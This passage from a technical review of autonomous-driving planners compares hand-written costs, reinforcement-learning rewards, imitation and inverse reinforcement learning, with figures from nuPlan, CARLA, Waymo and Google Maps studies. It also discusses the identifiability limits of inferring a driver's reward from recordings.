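For the path, the planner lays out rows of points covering at least the next eight seconds or 200 metres, joins them with smooth curves and searches for the cheapest route through them. Let f(s) be the car's sideways position after s metres. The cost is

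C = w₁∫f′² ds + w₂∫f″² ds + w₃∫f‴² ds + C_obstacle + ∫(f − g)² ds

The w₁ term penalises pointing away from the lane's direction, the w₂ term penalises curvature, and the w₃ term penalises changes in curvature. The last term penalises distance from g, the line the car would follow on an empty road, usually the centre of the lane. The obstacle cost is zero when an obstacle is far enough away, rises as the gap narrows and jumps to a very large value inside a safety buffer. Paths that leave the road also get a high penalty.

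The speed cost has a similar form. It is a weighted sum of the departure from a reference speed, the squared acceleration, the squared jerk and the closeness to obstacles. The penalty can be larger for driving above the reference speed than below it. A second optimisation then smooths each result within limits set by obstacles, traffic rules and the car's physical abilities. Fan and colleagues describe traffic law as a constraint the car must always obey, and decisions to yield, overtake or edge past an obstacle as negotiable.

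By May 2018, Baidu had tested the planner for 3,380 hours and about 68,000 kilometres on the road, and for more than 100,000 hours in simulation. Fan and colleagues consider this proof that it works, but they don't report how often a human driver took over. Baidu also gave no takeover counts for its road tests of the automatically tuned reward, so the mileage can't show whether the planner's cost function or the tuned reward produces better driving.

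### Why a repair in one scene causes a fault in another

The EM planner's four cost functions contain 14 weights, not counting the distances that define the obstacle cost. Fan and colleagues give the weights only as symbols. In daily tests, Baidu found scenes that an earlier, more rule-based planner handled badly, and engineers used such scenes to improve the system. Because every scene shares the same weights, engineers have to check a change to them against many other scenes.

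Suppose a simplified planner must choose between passing a cyclist and staying behind. Passing has a cost of w × 0.6, where w is a weight the engineers set and 0.6 measures how close the car would come to the cyclist. Staying behind has a cost of 8 for the speed lost over the next eight seconds. With w = 10, the cost of passing is 6, so the car squeezes past and the safety driver takes over. The engineers then raise w to 15, which increases the cost of passing to 9, so the car stays behind.

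The next day the car meets a parked delivery van with the same gap beside it. The numbers are the same, so the car waits again. It repeats the comparison in every planning cycle, so it never leaves. Lowering w would bring back the problem with the cyclist. The engineers need to add a term, with its own weight, that distinguishes parked vehicles from moving ones, and then test it on vehicles that look parked but are about to pull out.

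Fan and colleagues call this conflict safety versus passability. Their example is a rule that pauses a lane change whenever there is a vehicle behind, which is safe but can leave the car stuck in its lane. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the right balance also changes with region, weather and road type. It also notes that hand-written objectives in conventional planners have the same limitations as rewards in reinforcement learning.

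### A rule-based winner on nuPlan

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, ran into this problem with a single number. They were calibrating IDM, the car-following formula that Motional also used:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the gap it should keep. The constants a and δ set how strongly the car accelerates. Any single target speed made the car either aggressive or too slow in some scenes, so Dauner and colleagues let the planner choose among several target speeds in each scene.

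Their planner, PDM-Closed, works as follows:

1. Find the centre line of the route, and assume that every other road user will keep its present speed and direction.
2. Run IDM with five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, along the centre line and one metre to either side of it. This gives 15 proposals.
3. Simulate how the car would actually move if it tried to follow each proposal for four seconds.
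4. Score each simulation for traffic rules, progress and comfort, and choose the best. If even that one leads to a collision within two seconds, brake hard.

Dauner and colleagues tested it on nuPlan, the benchmark that Xiong and colleagues later used for FLoRA. nuPlan uses 1,300 hours of recorded driving, and each planner drives for 15 seconds at a time. Scores run from 0 to 100. The closed-loop score usually falls to zero if the car causes a collision, and the open-loop score measures how well the planner predicts the human driver's trajectory.

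| Planner | Type | Closed loop, recorded traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 93 | 92 | 42 |
| IDM | Rules | 76 | 77 | 38 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 73 | 72 | 64 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 59 | 55 | 83 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 53 | 50 | 82 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 50 | 54 | 86 |

Even plain IDM, a formula more than twenty years old, drove better than all the learned planners. PDM-Open predicted human driving best, although it received no information about other road users and extrapolated the car's motion along the centre line. When it drove the car, its errors accumulated, and in one published example it left the road. A version of PDM-Closed with a learned addition won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams, but the addition changed only the part of each plan beyond two seconds. nuPlan's controller does not use that part,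 so the learning improved the open-loop score without changing how the car drove.

The comparison strongly favoured PDM-Closed because its scoring function closely resembles nuPlan's metrics. The planner chose trajectories by nearly the same formula that the benchmark used to grade them, while the imitation planners had only human driving to learn from. In reactive traffic, the other cars also followed IDM, the model behind PDM-Closed's proposals. The result is good evidence that a simple planner can do well once someone has specified what counts as good driving. Engineers have no such specification for real roads, and IRL tries to infer one.

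PDM-Closed also never changes lanes, and it relies on a detailed map and near-perfect perception. Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that rule-based planners remain hard to deploy on real roads.

### A reward that prefers a crash to staying parked

PDM-Closed's scorer only has to rank 15 fairly sensible proposals. A hand-written reward for reinforcement learning is harder to design, because it must also give sensible values to any other behavior the learner tries.

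In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely. One of their checks compares a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost anyone would prefer the first, but seven of the nine reward functions for which they could do the calculation gave the car that crashed a higher total reward.

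One of the seven came from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator:

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

The terms are progress along the route in metres (d), speed in kilometres per hour (v), collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1 (c), and the share of the car that overlaps the pavement (s) or the opposite lane (o). Each Δ is the change since the last step. Knox and colleagues assumed a one-kilometre route, a speed of 60 kilometres per hour and a crash in the opposite lane that wrecks the car.

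| Drive | Progress | Speed | Damage | Opposite lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crashes halfway | 500 | 3 | −0.00002 | −2 | 501 |
| Arrives safely | 1,000 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1,003 |

The penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. A crash also forfeits the 500 points for the rest of the route, so a learner still has a reason to avoid crashing. But the penalty is too small when the choice is between a dangerous drive and no drive, for instance in thick fog, because setting off scores higher even if a crash halfway is certain.

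Under the two rewards that passed this check, a car that crashed very often would still score higher than one left parked. Knox and colleagues calculated the crash rate at which the two scores would be equal. Under the stricter reward, it was one crash for about every 25 successful trips of 40 metres, or roughly one per kilometre. They estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about 2,000 times less often.

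One reason to keep collision penalties low is that a learner crashes constantly at first and, if the penalty is very high, may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to a realistic value as the driving improves. All eight research teams that told them how they had designed their reward had adjusted it by trial and error until the learned policy looked satisfactory. This resembles tuning a planning cost, except that each attempt requires training a new policy. It can also produce a reward that works only with the algorithm and scenes used for tuning.

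### Waymo's safety reward on top of imitation

Waymo's researchers avoided writing a complete reward by combining a short one with imitation. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a policy to maximise

expected total reward + λ × log-probability of the human's actions

The policy is trained on demonstrations and a hand-written reward. Where recordings are plentiful, it learns to drive normally from the imitation term. In situations that human drivers rarely reach, it learns mostly from the reward, which addresses the distribution shift that hampers behaviour cloning.

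The reward has two terms. The collision term is zero if the car is at least a metre from the nearest vehicle and falls to −1 on contact. The off-road term is zero if the car is at least a metre inside the road edge, −1 at the edge and −2 a metre beyond it. The penalty per time step is therefore larger for driving a metre off the road than for touching another car. This reward passes Knox and colleagues' check, but by itself it gives the car no incentive to drive, because neither term can be positive and a car parked in a clear spot already gets the maximum of zero.

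Lu and colleagues used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. They used a classifier to find the scenes in which a Waymo planner was most likely to have a collision or near miss, and trained all the methods below on the hardest 10%. A failure is a ten-second segment in which the car collides or leaves the road. The hardest scenes came from a separate set of recordings, so the two failure columns are not directly comparable.

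| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, full test set | Progress compared with human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| Cloning plus reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction in failures of over 38%, compares the combined method with adversarial imitation on the hardest 1% of scenes. On the full test set, adversarial imitation failed slightly less often and covered more of the route, although the difference in failures is about as large as the variation between training runs. The combined method made less progress, as one would expect, because its reward did not include progress. When Lu and colleagues added a small reward for progress, the car went further with little loss of safety, but a large reward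 made it less safe.

They also sorted 40 failures of each policy by cause. Adversarial imitation clipped other objects 16 times and left the road 8 times, compared with 8 and 2 for the combined method. However, the combined method had 7 collisions after moving into the wrong lane or merging badly, and adversarial imitation had none. The reward contains no term for lanes. In another 15 cases, a vehicle replaying its recorded path drove into the car, a collision that a real driver might have avoided.

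### Paying only for progress

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) used no demonstrations in *CaRL*. Most earlier rewards for driving in CARLA added up separate terms for speed, position and heading, each measured against a "desired" value calculated by hand-written rules. *CaRL* found that one popular reward of this kind, from a planner called Roach, sometimes taught the car to wait at green lights. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car collects the full speed reward at every step. CARLA's lights are red for much longer than they are green, so a car that waits through the green phase soon collects that reward again.

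Their own reward for each time step is

r = (percentage of the route completed) × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

Each factor p is 1 if the car obeys a particular rule and less than 1 if the car breaks it, for example by speeding. A collision ends the drive, and T subtracts one further point for a collision or running a red light. If the car covers 0.2% of the route in a step while breaking a rule with a factor of 0.5, it earns 0.1. The whole route is worth 100 points, so the car can't accumulate reward indefinitely by standing still.

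This reward would also fail Knox and colleagues' check, because a car that crashes halfway ends with 49 points (50 minus a penalty of 1), while a parked car gets none. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept T small so that the learner would not be punished for starting to drive. A reward that works well early in training can therefore be a poor description of what people want. This need not harm the resulting policy, as long as the policy becomes good enough to finish its routes and nobody uses the reward to judge whether a risky drive is worth making.

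The simple reward worked better with larger-scale training. With 256 samples in each update, the policy trained on Roach's reward scored 34 out of 100 in CARLA and the one trained on the simple reward scored 21. With 1,024 samples, the policy trained on Roach's reward scored 2 and the one trained on the simple reward scored 38. Training on 300 million samples raised the simple-reward policy's score to 64. A rule-based planner scored higher, at 73, but it had special rules for the test's scenario types and was given the upcoming type in advance.

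Jaeger and colleagues also tested their planner on nuPlan, where they added a constant bonus at every step to keep the car driving carefully after it finished its route. They ran the competing planners themselves on the same 1,118 scenes.

| Planner | Source of its decisions | Recorded traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the human's drive | Recording | 93.5 | 80.3 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.8 | 92.1 |
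| PLUTO | Imitation plus hand-written scoring | 92.6 | 89.7 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.6 | 82.7 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.6 | 76.1 |

Within two years, the gap between PDM-Closed and the best purely learned planner in recorded traffic shrank from 20 points to 1.5. Replaying the human's drive scores only 80.3 in reactive traffic because the other cars no longer behave as they did when the human drove. The imitation planners have the same difficulty, while the planner trained by trial and error loses hardly any points. Its reward, like PDM-Closed's scorer, was also close to the benchmark's metrics.

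### CarPlanner's debt to human driving

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) reported that *CarPlanner* was the first planner trained by reinforcement learning to beat the best rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, on nuPlan. On 261 scenes with recorded traffic, CarPlanner scored 94.07 and PDM-Closed scored 90.05. PDM-Closed was slightly ahead in reactive traffic, with 91.64 against 91.1. On another set of 318 scenes with recorded traffic, CarPlanner led by only 0.24 points, which is less than the average score would change if one scene went from a perfect score to zero.

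CarPlanner's reward subtracts the distance between the car and the human's recorded position, and subtracts one more point for each planned position that results in a collision or lies outside the drivable area. The training signal comes mostly from the human demonstration, with hand-written penalties added. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of removing each part.

| Reward used in training | Overall score | Progress |
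|---|---|---|
| Penalties only | 31.79 | 33.10 |
| Distance from human only | 90.44 | 93.33 |
| Both | 94.07 | 95.06 |

With only the penalties, the car tended to stand still, because it started in a safe place and moving could only add penalties. Low collision penalties are meant to prevent this. The human's trajectory gave the car an incentive to move without anyone having to decide how much to reward progress.

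The reinforcement learning seems to have contributed little. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same architecture by imitation, with the settings that suited imitation best, it scored 93.41, which was 0.66 points lower than with reinforcement learning. Their reinforcement learning also discounted the future so steeply that a reward two steps ahead counted for 1% of its value. Training that gives so little weight to later rewards, and bases most of the reward on staying near the human's path, is close to behaviour cloning. Hand-written scores for safety, progress and comfort also helped to select the final trajectory at test time.

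### Self-play

In self-play, copies of one policy control all the road users in a simulator and learn from driving among one another. The training signal is a hand-written reward, and the simulator generates the data. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues showed with Gigaflow in 2025 that this can produce robust driving without any human recordings. According to *SHRED* (2026), Gigaflow trained one policy to act as vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, all moving according to the same vehicle model. The variety in their behaviour came mostly from extra inputs to the network. Simulators for self-play represent road users as simple objects because, according to *TerraZero* (2026), learning rare situations from scratch takes orders of magnitude more steps than a simulator that renders camera images can supply.

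Others have found the approach hard to reproduce. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they are eventually meant to drive. In purpose-built tests, the policies drove through intersections without collisions and almost always turned from the correct lane, but they performed worse than Gigaflow on standard benchmarks. They also exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate.

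Self-play naturally produces that last fault. If every other driver is a copy of the policy, the policy can learn to pull out in front of them because they always brake. Human drivers have other habits, and a reward for safety and progress contains no information about them. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. It adds a reward for human-like driving, derived from a large model of how road users move.

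SPACeR's reward is closer to the original idea of IRL than the rewards in some methods called IRL. Under the maximum entropy model, probabilities and rewards are equivalent, so a reward like SPACeR's, based on the probabilities of a model trained on human driving, is in effect inferred from demonstrations. By contrast, Lu and colleagues' classification of learning methods for driving groups IRL with adversarial imitation, which usually leaves no reusable reward.

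### Ratings where the recorded drive is a poor standard

A recorded drive shows only one acceptable response to a scene. Suppose a mattress is lying in the road and the human driver passes it on the left. A planner that passes it just as safely on the right ends up three metres from the human's path, while one that drives over the mattress ends up 1.5 metres away and so scores better on distance.

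Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) dataset replaces the recorded drive with human judgements in scenes like this. Waymo selected its 4,021 driving segments, about 12 hours in total, to show situations that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. Planners receive images from eight cameras, the car's own motion and a routing instruction. People rated several possible trajectories at selected moments, and the Rater Feedback Score measures how closely a planner's output matches the ones they preferred. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents the score as a complement to measures of distance from the recorded drive.

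A plan can get credit for passing the mattress on either side if the raters saw both options, but a good plan that resembles none of the rated trajectories may still get a low score. The evaluation is also open-loop.

Waymo created the score to evaluate planners, but the ratings can also serve as training data. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) describes experiments with a driving model that reasons in words before it produces a trajectory. The model stays fixed, and a small controller sets the strength of the guidance. Of the 478 rated moments in the validation set, 120 were used for training and 358 for testing. One of the controllers is a regression fitted directly to the rating-based scores, so it learns from human judgement. But 120 examples are only enough to adjust a setting or two in a model that has already learned to drive from another source.

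Human ratings are scarce, which is one reason to use AI judgments instead. Gen-Drive, a planner in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, first learns to generate trajectories by imitation. Reinforcement learning then fine-tunes it using a reward model trained on an AI system's preferences. These preferences are comparisons, like Aurora's preference labels, but Aurora's come from people. On the set of 318 nuPlan scenes, fine-tuning raised Gen-Drive's overall score from 85.12 to 87.53 and improved both its collision and progress scores. PDM-Closed scored 91.21 on the same scenes.

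An AI judge can compare far more trajectories than human raters can, but its preferences are only a substitute for theirs. If it consistently favors smooth trajectories that pass too close to pedestrians, the reward model will learn that preference, and reinforcement learning will search for more ways to satisfy it. Knox and colleagues' comparison of a parked car with a crash would be an easy test of such a model because it requires only the reward for each case. The test works whether the reward came from an engineer, a rater or a demonstration.

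## Computation, identifiability and the limits of demonstrations

Recordings of human driving are plentiful, but most planners that learned from them also relied on rules, penalties or ratings. Reward inference may need these additions because it takes too much computation, because many different rewards can explain the same driving, or because ordinary driving contains too little information about danger. Faster computers would ease only the first of these problems.

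### A planning problem inside every update

An IRL program that considers every path has to plan again after each change to the reward, so training can require solving millions of planning problems. With value iteration, the work for each example is roughly the number of states times the number of moves times the number of sweeps. A grid of 10,000 cells with four moves and 150 sweeps takes six million small calculations for a single short path.

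Traffic makes this much worse. Suppose that four numbers describe a car (two for position, one for speed and one for heading) and that each can take 20 values. One car then has 160,000 possible states, two have 25.6 billion, and three have about four quadrillion. Scoring a limited set of candidate trajectories avoids searching all these states, but the inferred reward then depends on which candidates are chosen. It was less clear whether IRL could still consider every path in a very large problem.

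### Google's worldwide road network

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, showed that inverse reinforcement learning can scale to a road network with about 200 million states, at least for choosing routes. The task resembles that of the earlier taxi study, which used a network with 300,000 states. The training data consist of 110 million trips by people using Google's navigation. Wulfmeier, who had developed the Oxford cost maps, co-wrote the paper.

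The team divided the world into regions, each with its own reward model, and trained the models in parallel. They also compressed the network, mainly by merging road segments that leave the driver no choice, which made training 2.7 times faster. Their new algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP), is a compromise between maximum entropy IRL, which averages over all paths, and maximum margin planning, which uses only the best one. Each update has four steps:

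1. Use Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find shortest paths, to compute the best total reward from every road segment to the destination.
2. Starting from those values, run H rounds of the averaging calculation from maximum entropy IRL.
3. From each point on the recorded route, follow the resulting probabilities for H segments and the single best path after that.
4. Compare this expected road use with the recorded route, and adjust the reward.

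If the horizon H is zero, RHIP reduces to maximum margin planning, and if H is infinite, it becomes maximum entropy IRL. With a horizon of ten segments, RHIP produced the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL.

A finite horizon also keeps the partition function from becoming infinite, which can happen on any network with loops. Suppose every junction has two ways on and each segment has a cost of c. With each extra segment, the number of paths doubles and the weight of each path shrinks by a factor of e^c. If c is below 0.69, the number of paths grows faster than their weights shrink, so the partition function is infinite. When Barnes and colleagues trained with maximum entropy IRL, the loss spiked as costs approached zero, and they had to choose starting values and learning rates carefully to control this.

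Training Google's final model took 1.4 GPU-years, or about 0.4 seconds per training route. The Oxford method needed about the same time for each path on its 10,000-cell grid. The hardware differed and Google had split its road network into regions, but the comparison shows how far engineering can reduce the computation needed for planning.

Worldwide, the share of driving routes that exactly matched the one the person took rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. The average overlap between the two routes rose less, from 0.69 to 0.72. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, the relative gain in exact matches was about 24%, but that figure comes from a test in nine metropolitan areas.

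| Reward | Parameters in the worldwide model | Exact route match |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time | – | 40.3% |
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | – | 42.7% |
| RHIP, weighted sum of features | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| RHIP, deep network | 144,000 | 46.3% |
| RHIP, one number per road segment | 360 million | 49.3% |
| RHIP, deep network plus one number per segment | 360 million | 50.3% |

Maximum entropy IRL with the largest reward model reached 50.1%, so RHIP mainly saved time. The deep network did only slightly better than a weighted sum. The largest gain came from giving every road segment its own reward parameter, which is closer to memorising the map than finding a compact description of what drivers want.

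Some of these numbers correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, Google's data marked a road as private because it had a gate, so the old system sent drivers on a long detour. The gate is almost never closed and people regularly drove through, so IRL gave that segment a large positive reward. This improves routes in Nottingham but provides no information about gates elsewhere.

In *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, Barnes (2023) describes improvements for users in live A/B experiments, which give some people the new routes and others the old ones. He does not report that Google launched the model for everyone.

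### Why a route is easier than a manoeuvre

Google's result shows that IRL can scale, but choosing a route avoids most of what makes driving hard. A road network has a finite number of segments, and a driver who turns left at a junction reliably arrives on the expected one. Most junctions offer only a few choices. An average trip in the data crosses about 100 segments in 13 minutes, whereas a car's planner may make 100 decisions in ten seconds.

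The route model also contains no other road users who react to the driver's choices, only fixed estimates of travel time based on past traffic. Mistakes in choosing a speed are also more serious than mistakes in choosing a route, because they can cause a crash rather than a delay of a few minutes.

IRL also suits routing because the same road rewards apply to every destination. Google can therefore compute the reward of every segment in advance, store the results and answer each request with a fast graph search. A car driving in traffic has to evaluate its reward again in each scene, because the exact arrangement of vehicles hardly ever recurs.

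### Starting the search from recorded states

Barnes and colleagues reduced the computation needed to solve the planning problem inside each update. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues tried to avoid solving that problem in full. Their co-author Bagnell was then at both Aurora and Carnegie Mellon.

"Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning" (Swamy et al., 2023) proves that the number of interactions with the environment that standard IRL needs grows, in the worst case, as A^T, where A is the number of actions and T the number of steps. With five actions and 16 steps, A^T is about 150 billion. The worst case resembles a combination lock, where a learner gets no hint that it is on the right track until it has entered the whole sequence.

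Demonstrations contain most of the correct sequence of actions, so the learner can start from states that the human reached instead of always starting at the beginning. In one version of the method, it first learns what to do at the last step, then at the second-to-last, and so on. The number of interactions it needs then grows only polynomially with the number of steps, T. Driving simulators that replay recordings already allow this because they can place the car at any moment of a human's drive, but it is not possible on a real road.

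However, a learner that always starts from human states gets little practice at reaching them, so in the worst case its errors grow with T², as in behaviour cloning. Swamy and colleagues therefore start some runs from human states and others from the task's usual starting states. This mixed method learned faster than standard adversarial imitation on four of five simulated tasks, which involved walking robots and mazes but no cars.

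The evidence suggests that computation limited the early grid methods more than it limits IRL now. Companies that score candidate trajectories avoid most of the computation, Google has reduced it for a worldwide road network, and theory offers ways to avoid the worst case. These advances do not determine whether the recovered reward is correct.

### Many rewards for one driver

Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, even when it is recorded perfectly. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* called this problem degeneracy. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible convention, but it doesn't show that the chosen reward matches what the person wants.

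Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does potential shaping, which *Policy invariance under reward transformations* analyses. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state. Then replace the reward R for moving from state s to state s′ with

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the amount by which each further step into the future reduces the value of a reward. The added terms cancel over time, whatever the driver does.

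For example, let Φ be 5 in the overtaking lane and 0 in the other lane, with γ = 0.9. The new reward adds 4.5 when the car moves into the overtaking lane, subtracts 0.5 for each step it stays there and subtracts 5 when it moves back. The table adds up these changes for an overtake with two steps in the overtaking lane.

| Step | Change in reward | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.8 | Value at γ = 1 |
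|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move out | +4.5 | +4.50 | +4.50 | +4.5 |
| Stay out | −0.5 | −0.45 | −0.40 | −0.5 |
| Stay out | −0.5 | −0.41 | −0.32 | −0.5 |
| Move back | −5.0 | −3.65 | −2.56 | −5.0 |
| Total | | 0 | +1.22 | −1.5 |

A planner with the original discount factor drives exactly as before. But an engineer who reads the new reward might conclude that the driver enjoys pulling out. A planner that discounts the future more heavily would gain 1.22 points by moving out and back without overtaking anything, and one that plans only two steps ahead would include the bonus for moving out but not the penalty for moving back.

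Changes in the physics of driving cause a similar problem. Suppose that braking on a certain bend makes the car slide one time in ten. One reward subtracts 10 points for each slide, and another subtracts 1 point each time the driver brakes there, whether or not the car slides. Both subtract an average of 1 point each time the driver brakes, so the same driving fits both. On ice, where braking makes the car slide half the time, the first reward subtracts an average of 5 points and the second still subtracts 1, so only the first gives a planner more reason to slow down before the bend.

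Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a reward learned under one set of dynamics and used under another can be at the maximum distance from the true reward, even if the dynamics differ in a single state. The same holds for a change in the discount factor. They measure distance on a scale from 0, where two rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1.

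These are worst cases over all possible rewards. A scorer with six features, like Motional's, cannot represent most of the strange alternative rewards. If one feature measures sliding and none measures braking on a particular bend, the program can only attribute the driver's caution to the risk of sliding. How well the learned reward transfers to ice then depends on the engineer's choice of features, and the recordings are not enough to confirm that choice.

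### Watching the same preferences under different conditions

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much information is missing and what would supply it. They assume that the person chooses actions with probabilities π(a|s) that depend on both the reward and future value, and that the reward depends only on the state and action. Even someone who knows π exactly can choose any function v of the state and find a reward that fits:

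reward(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state)

Here λ sets how random the person's choices are. Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. The simulated motorway in You et al. has 960 states and five actions, so a general reward consists of 4,800 numbers. The action probabilities in each state must sum to one, so they provide only 3,840 independent values. That leaves 960 free numbers, one for each state.

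The ambiguity nearly disappears if the program observes behaviour driven by the same reward under two different discount factors, or under sufficiently different dynamics. Only an added constant remains unknown, and it has no effect on behaviour. For instance, ice distinguishes a driver whose reward penalizes sliding, and who therefore slows down more there, from one whose reward penalizes only braking.

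A haulage company could in principle collect such data by recording the same drivers with full and empty trailers. But the theorem requires the drivers' preferences to stay the same and their action probabilities to be known in every state, including dangerous ones. Cao and colleagues also warn that if the two sets of conditions are too similar, small errors in estimating the behaviour can cause large errors in the estimated reward. Recordings of a cautious driver in a van and an aggressive one in a sports car would not qualify, because the rewards differ as well as the dynamics.

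### When the model of the driver is wrong

All these results assume that the program has the right model of how people turn preferences into actions. Suppose a driver underestimates stopping distances on wet roads and so regularly brakes too late. A program built on the assumption that the driver knows the true stopping distance will wrongly infer that the driver cares little about avoiding collisions.

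Skalse and Abate determined exactly which errors the standard models of human behavior tolerate. The model that assumes people behave perfectly tolerates none. The Boltzmann model, which is closely related to the maximum entropy model, assumes that people are exponentially more likely to take better actions. The reward it infers leads to the correct optimal policy as long as the person takes the best action most often in every situation and takes every other action occasionally. If the reward has to rank all policies correctly, the model tolerates only a wrong estimate of how noisy the person's choices are. Neither the Boltzmann model nor the maximum entropy model tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics.

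By the more lenient standard, occasional random mistakes do little harm, because the best action is still the most common. Inattention can do more harm because its errors all go in one direction. A distracted driver reacts to brake lights too late, never too early. If most drivers are still holding their speed half a second after the car ahead brakes, holding speed is the most common action at that moment, and a program that doesn't account for reaction time will treat it as the best one.

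In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that a very mild error in the model of behaviour can cause very large errors in the reward. But they are mainly concerned with learning what people want, and they note that a reward can help a machine imitate someone without being that person's true reward. Most of the driving systems need only a reward that helps them imitate. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which better models of behaviour reduced the error in the reward, so improving the model can still help.

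Armstrong and Mindermann prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that choosing the simplest overall explanation is not enough for a program to learn both the reward and the model of behaviour, because a preference for simplicity always admits degenerate explanations. For example, a driver who follows one second behind the car ahead may like short gaps, or may want a two-second gap and misjudge the distance. If both explanations predict the same driving, more recordings cannot separate them, and the simpler one may be false.

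### Moving a reward to another region

In Google's study, Barnes and colleagues tested transfer directly by applying each region's reward model to the other regions, where it performed worse. They attribute this to local preferences. Because of this result, they rejected training in one small area and using the reward everywhere, which would have needed less computation.

The test does not show how much of the drop comes from preferences. Drivers in Cairo and Cologne may want the same things but face different road surfaces, map errors and traffic, and if the reward leaves out those differences, its learned weights will partly reflect them. In the swerve experiment by Gu and colleagues, which was much smaller in scale, parameters that fitted one arrangement of cones also did badly on another. In both cases the reward had adapted to the conditions in which it was learned, so it worked less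 well in others.

A driving company could test whether a learned reward transfers by using it unchanged in a new city or vehicle and comparing takeovers with those under a reward trained for that setting. If the planner drove badly with the old reward but well with the new one, the old reward would be the cause. If it drove badly with both, the cause would be perception, prediction or the candidate trajectories.

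### What crash-free recordings leave open

Recordings of ordinary driving contain little information about how bad a crash is, because drivers almost always avoid one. Suppose a driver could either continue safely or hit something at each of 1,000 recorded moments, and the two options are otherwise equal. Under maximum entropy IRL with a collision penalty of c, the probability of hitting something at each moment is 1/(1 + e^c).

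| Collision penalty | Probability of a collision at each moment | Chance of 1,000 moments without one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 95.6% |
| 20 | 0.0000002% | 99.9998% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | practically 100% |

A thousand safe choices rule out a penalty of 5 but hardly distinguish 10 from 1,000. Recording ten times as many safe moments of the same kind raises the lowest plausible penalty by only about 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten. A higher penalty always fits the data slightly better, so training would raise it indefinitely if nothing stopped it. The final value therefore depends on when the engineers stop training or how they limit the weights. Huang and colleagues fixed this weight at −10.

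The size of the collision penalty matters when the planner has to weigh comfort against a small risk. If gentle braking reduces comfort by 1 point and removes a 1% chance of a collision, it is worthwhile only if the penalty exceeds 100 points. A planner with a penalty of 20 keeps going and one with a penalty of 1,000 brakes, although both penalties fit the recordings equally well.

Near-crashes would help to estimate the penalty drivers assign to a crash, because people visibly trade comfort or time for safety in them. If most drivers brake when the risk of a crash is 1%, their penalty for a crash is probably more than 100 times the cost of braking. But near-crashes are rare, and drivers often handle them badly.

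Ordinary driving provides some information about risk, because drivers constantly choose their following distances. But extrapolating the penalty from a two-second gap to a collision depends on the formula the engineer chose for the feature.

Bad habits are a separate problem because, unlike crashes, they are common in recorded driving. If most drivers in the data exceed the speed limit on a wide, empty road, an accurate model of them will too. Barnes and colleagues removed loops and poor GPS traces from their trip data and had routing-data experts help clean it, but they still expected their model to learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want.

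### Negative examples, labels and constraints

Developers don't have to rely on demonstrations alone. A simulator can generate as many collisions as they want, and a training program can use these as negative examples. Uber's margin penalty used sampled trajectories in the same way. Preference labels like Aurora's and hard rules like Motional's safety filter can also supply information missing from the recordings.

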